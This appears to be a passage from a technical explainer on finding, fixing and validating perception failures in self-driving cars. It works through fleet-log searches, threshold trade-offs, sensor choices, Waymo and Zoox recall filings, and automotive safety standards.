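If a search of the fleet's logs finds 200 similar misses and half of them happened at noon, a longer exposure at dusk won't fix them all. Even without a search, the distance a fleet has driven gives a rough idea of whether an incident is likely to be unique. In its *PE25013 Open Resume*, NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, after one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency judged that similar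 incidents had probably happened before. Engineers would still need the logs to find out what those incidents had in common.

An engineer who searches stored object lists for pedestrians at dusk will find only the ones the car detected. Including low-scoring candidates adds people just below the threshold, such as the invented dusk pedestrian with her score of 0.33. The search will still miss the network's most complete failures, where it produced no candidate for a person.

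Engineers therefore need triggers that don't depend on what the network detected in that frame. Another sensor can provide one, for example when lidar shows a cluster of points crossing the road at walking speed without a camera box around it. Software can also use later frames. If a pedestrian first appears on the object list 12 metres ahead, she was nearby a second earlier, so software can track her backwards through the recording and flag the frames in which the detector should have found her. Driver interventions, such as hard braking when the object list shows nothing ahead, can reveal people whom the car never detected. People outside the car can also report incidents. According to the NTSB, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported Waymo cars passing stopped buses.

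Each trigger misses some failures. Fog can weaken the lidar along with the camera, and a driver won't brake for a pedestrian who steps back onto the kerb. Most hits will be false alarms, such as a bush that the lidar detects as a person, so someone has to review them.

If two triggers work independently, their overlap gives an estimate of how many misses both overlooked. Suppose the lidar trigger finds 60 real misses and driver interventions find 40, with 20 on both lists (invented numbers). Interventions caught a third of the misses that lidar found, so 40 is probably about a third of the total:

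N = 60 × 40 / 20 = 120

The two lists contain 80 different misses, which leaves about 40 that nobody has found. The true number is higher if both triggers tend to catch the same easy cases, such as pedestrians close to the car.

Before anyone starts designing a fix, the team should set some of these events aside for testing it.

### What each remedy repairs

| Remedy | What it can repair | Main cost | Main risk |
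|---|---|---|---|
| New training data | Weakness on rare or wrongly labelled scenes | Collection, labelling and retraining | New misses in scenes that worked before |
| Lower score threshold | Thin margins | Very little | False detections and false braking |
| Higher precision in sensitive layers | Losses from quantization | Computing time | Late or dropped frames |
| Camera or image-processing changes | Poor exposure, flare, lost contrast | Tuning, or new parts in every car | Images unlike the training data |
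| Another type of sensor | Objects that cameras can't see | Hardware and new fusion software | False alarms when sensors disagree |
| Limits on where and when the car may operate | Exposure to the danger, but not the weakness itself | Lost service | Conditions that nobody predicted |
| Better degradation detection | Late or missing warnings | Development and testing | Needless warnings, or a driver who doesn't react |

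New data helps only if the labels are right. In the hypothetical case of people pushing bicycles, another thousand images labelled under the old guide would have reinforced the error. Retraining also changes weights that affect every scene. Adding a small set of weights, as in *Recti-Q*, leaves the original weights unchanged but can still change decisions on any image.

Higher precision is a good fix when a ladder test shows that one layer causes the accuracy loss. But it also slows the network, which would make the problem worse if the car failed to detect a pedestrian because a frame arrived late.

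Operating limits are usually the quickest remedy, because they don't require a new network. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's recall notice to NHTSA, describes an empty car that reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its 3,791 cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It called this an interim remedy, and NHTSA told it to file an amended report describing the final one.

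Such limits work only if someone predicts where the danger will be. In WFTV's *Software flaw causes Waymo vehicles to misidentify floodwater as road* (2026), a passenger in Atlanta says a car drove into flooded streets twice in one ride, soon after the problem became public. WFTV attributes the problem to software that misclassifies floodwater as asphalt. Waymo says the car in the April incident had detected the water. If so, the error was in the decision to continue, and better detection alone would not have stopped the car.

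Better degradation detection doesn't improve the car's perception, and Tesla itself concluded that its update may have affected only three of the nine crashes. A driverless car has nobody on board to warn, so it has to slow down or stop by itself. If it stops in smoke, it can block a fire engine.

### A lower threshold, worked through

Suppose a fleet's cars need to brake for a pedestrian 200 times a day, and the team is considering a lower score threshold. The table gives invented results for three settings.

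| Threshold | Recall | Misses per day | False brakings per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 95.0% | 10 | 4 |
| 0.30 | 96.5% | 7 | 10 |
| 0.30 where lidar also finds an object, 0.35 elsewhere | 96.0% | 8 | 5 |

Lowering the threshold everywhere prevents three misses a day and adds six false brakings. That is worthwhile if the average miss does more than twice as much harm as the average false braking. Hitting a pedestrian is far worse than stopping for nothing, but many misses end harmlessly because the driver brakes or the car detects the person a moment later, and a sudden stop on a motorway can cause a serious crash. The team has to estimate both kinds of harm from its own records, and the answer may differ between city streets and motorways.

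The combined rule prevents two misses but adds one false braking. Using 0.30 everywhere instead prevents one more miss but adds five more false brakings, which is a much worse trade-off. A team that compared only the first two rows wouldn't notice this.

With a threshold of 0.30, the car detects the pedestrian at dusk, but her score is only 0.03 above the threshold, the same margin as in the frame before the car lost her. The car would miss her again on a slightly darker street.

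### Cameras alone, or several kinds of sensor

Whether to add another type of sensor is the most disputed of these choices. Musk argued for Tesla's camera-only approach in the post about radar that Jalopnik quotes. He said that humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and silicon neural networks are the way to a general solution. The engineering argument is that radar can conflict with the camera. If radar shows an obstacle that the camera doesn't, the software must either brake, perhaps for a false echo, or ignore the radar, which then adds little. Cameras are also cheap, and a company that uses only cameras can collect the same kind of training data from every car.

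Jalopnik replies that a car should use senses better than human ones if they are available, and that the conditions that trouble Tesla's cameras have little effect on radar or lidar. That is a fair description of radar, but bad weather degrades lidar data too. The human analogy is weak because people can't see through fog either, and careful drivers slow down in it. NHTSA reports that Tesla introduced degradation detection when it began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021, so the company apparently expected its cameras to have trouble at times.

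Vehicles reflect radar well, so radar could plausibly have helped in the crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. But NHTSA hasn't published a test of this, and many car radars discount echoes from stationary objects because bridges and signs produce them too.

Waymo's and Zoox's robotaxis carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, and both companies have still had to recall their software after failures, so extra sensors are not enough on their own. We can't judge from these recalls whether or how much the sensors help, because nobody knows how many objects the same cars would have missed with cameras alone.

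The most important factor is how often the sensors miss the same objects. Suppose the camera and the radar each miss 10% of vehicles in fog. If their misses are independent, 1% of vehicles go undetected by both. If the radar misses half of the vehicles that the camera misses, that figure is 5%. A company can measure this overlap by recording both sensors on the same drives and checking how many of the camera's misses the radar caught. It can also count the false alarms that would result from trusting the radar alone.

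If a camera system misses a pedestrian in dense fog or dust, the case for adding a second type of sensor is strong, because training cannot recover light that never reached the lens. The case is weaker if the image showed the pedestrian clearly but the network gave her a low score. Better training could fix that fault without new hardware, although a second sensor might still protect against undiscovered weaknesses.

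### Why passing the original incident proves little

Many changes would raise a score from 0.33 to 0.35, including some unrelated to the cause of the failure. Suppose a team retrains the network several times on the same data, from different random starting weights, and the dusk pedestrian's scores average 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.04 (invented numbers). About 69% of these networks would score her at 0.35 or higher and detect her, without any fix. The team is investigating her only because the original network was among the other 31%.

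Training on frames from the incident makes the test even weaker, because the network may learn to recognise that street and that coat without getting better at detecting other people at dusk.

A danger can return in a different form after a fix, as it did with Waymo's cars at freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six of them drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes that improved awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. The software could have handled the Phoenix recordings perfectly in a test and still made this mistake.

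On 16 June, Waymo began installing software meant to recognise construction zones better and give them more weight against other hazards. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. In November, Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes and one over police hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of cars at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet. The Straits Times reports in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that California had barred Waymo from its freeways and that the company had stopped using freeways across the US. Waymo said the new recall stemmed from unusual circumstances and that nobody was hurt. The June software may still have handled the scenes from April and May correctly.

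### Checking the fix

The incident frames are still a sensible place to start, because a fix that fails on them can be rejected with little effort. The team runs the old and new software on the same frames and compares the margins as well as the decisions. An increase in the margin from 0.33 to 0.36 may only be the usual variation between retrained networks, but an increase to 0.60 probably isn't.

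The team should next test the network on the similar events it set aside. These should come from places and dates that are not in the new training data. If one frame from a junction is in the training set and another is in the test set, the network may pass by recognising the junction. Using separate dates makes it less likely that the two sets share the same weather, roadworks and passers-by.

These events are in the set because the old software missed them, so almost any new version will appear to do better. Suppose the new network detects 42 of 60. To interpret that result, the team needs a control, such as a network retrained without the new data. If the control detects 18, the new data accounts for about 24 of the 42 detections.

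The team then runs both versions on a regression set, a large collection of ordinary and difficult scenes chosen before work on the fix began and not changed since. It compares the results object by object, using McNemar's test to compare the number of detections lost with the number gained, and checks each important slice of the data and the false detections. If engineers correct a label, they should correct it for both versions. They should also look just as critically at the scenes where the new version did well, because they will be tempted to remove scenes it fails on the grounds that the labels look doubtful.

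All of these results need to be confirmed by running the compiled model on the vehicle's own chip. Retraining changes the range of activations, so quantizer ranges chosen for the old network may clip values in the new one. Testing the whole stack there also shows whether frames arrive on time and whether the tracker still works well with the new detections.

The last step is to release the new software in stages. It can first run in shadow mode, processing live sensor data while the old software drives. This shows where the two versions disagree without risk, but it can't show how traffic would react if the new software braked. A small group of cars then drives with the new version before the rest receive it. The team should decide in advance which results would stop the release, and keep the old version ready to reinstall. Tesla released version 15 of FSD to members of its Early Access Program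 in November 2026 and planned a wide release for December, according to Teslarati. Volunteers can reveal many problems, but they may not drive in the conditions that caused a particular miss.

A short trial can't confirm that a rare miss has become rarer. If the old software had one such miss in every 10,000 hours, then by the 3/n rule the team needs 30,000 hours without a miss to be 95% confident that the new rate is lower. A hundred cars driving 10 hours a day would take 30 days to log those hours. If the miss occurs only in fog, a month of clear weather provides no evidence. The team also has to count misses with the same independent triggers it used in its search, because otherwise a network that detects less could appear to have improved.

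### Incidents after the remedy date

Waymo's school-bus recall shows why teams have to keep counting failures after they release a fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that in December Waymo said it believed the fixes were sufficient, and that it declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts.

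In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of the remedy because most of the incidents reported in its investigation had happened after the update. The update therefore did not end the problem, but it is harder to tell whether it made incidents less frequent. Most reports could date from after the update even if the rate had fallen, because that period was long and more people were watching for violations. A fair comparison would use incidents per encounter with a stopped bus, before and after the update. The later incidents may also have a different cause from the one Waymo fixed, which NHTSA's review is meant to determine.

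### Two recall filings, read closely

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole at low speed while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. The company's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles. Waymo lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

1. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
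2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The filing doesn't define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do. If so, the car had detected the pole and misjudged it. The fourth condition means that a rubbish bin beside a pole could have prevented a crash, so other cars may have avoided poles only because another object was nearby. Searching for poles with low damage scores would find those cases, which a search for collisions would miss.

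Waymo changed both the software and the map. This is sensible, since each can serve as a backup for the other if the software misjudges a pole or the map leaves one out. But making both changes doesn't show whether either would have been enough alone.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported a failure more like Tesla's crashes in poor visibility. On 20 June 2026, one of its empty cars encountered heavy smoke that hid a fire scene with no cones around it. The car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed under remote guidance. Zoox filed the first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) on 8 July. By then it had strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from fires but had not yet released new software. According to the amended version of 16 July, all 105 cars received an update on 15 July.

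| | Waymo, 2024 | Zoox, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | Four conditions that together allow a collision | Software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke |
| Cause | Field marked "not reported" | Field left blank |
| Similar events | No search described | A review found no others |
| Remedy | Software and map updates | Avoiding fire scenes, then a software update |
| Verification | Software called "fully-validated", with no results | No tests described |

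The Robot Report quotes Waymo as saying that the update corrects an error in the software that "assigns a low damage score" to the pole. This identifies the faulty output but not its cause, which could be the training data, the labels or a badly chosen rule. Waymo began installing the new software eight days after the collision, and outsiders can't tell what the company's validation covered in that time.

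Zoox says it investigated the root cause, but the public filing doesn't include the result or describe how Zoox looked for similar events. If engineers searched for smoke that the cars had recognised, they would have missed the most important cases, in which the cars failed to recognise it. The filing also omits how often the fleet had encountered heavy smoke. One failure in one encounter would be much more worrying than one in a hundred. Even if the search was complete, a single event is weak evidence that such failures are rare. Given one event, the usual 95% interval for the true average is 0.03 to 5.6 events over the same amount of driving.

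A good test of the smoke remedy would also check where the car stops, because a car that recognises smoke but halts across the only open lane would pass a perception test and still block the fire crew. *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the top US auto safety official warned a week before the recall of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders.

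The companies may have done thorough tests that they didn't publish. NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of a defect but none for tests of the remedy.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, deals with malfunctions such as a failed chip or a programming error. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, a subject called "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

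Under ISO 21448, developers look for functional insufficiencies, such as a detector that gives low scores to people in dark clothing, and for triggering conditions, such as dusk, that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. They classify each scenario as hazardous or not, and as known or unknown. They have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and test the result. They also have to search for unknown ones, for example through long road tests and varied simulation, and justify accepting the remaining risk. Monitoring continues after release, because a miss on the road can reveal a hazardous scenario that the developers didn't know about and now have to address.

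ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, extends this work to artificial intelligence in vehicles. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the AI system, specify what its datasets must contain, analyse its errors, test it, monitor it in use and assemble the evidence into an argument that it is safe enough. For the pedestrian at dusk, a team would have to state how many similar pedestrians were in its training and test data and explain why that number was adequate. Neither document sets a minimum recall for pedestrians, so two developers could follow both and accept different miss rates.

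ISO documents are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. In the US, binding competency standards for automated vehicles were still only planned in July 2026. NHTSA aimed to finalize them before the end of President Trump's current term, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*. On 31 July, NHTSA (2026) granted Zoox a two-year exemption under its existing rules. Exemptions can carry reporting duties. An exemption programme required Zoox to tell the agency about the smoke incident, and the company did so five days after the incident.
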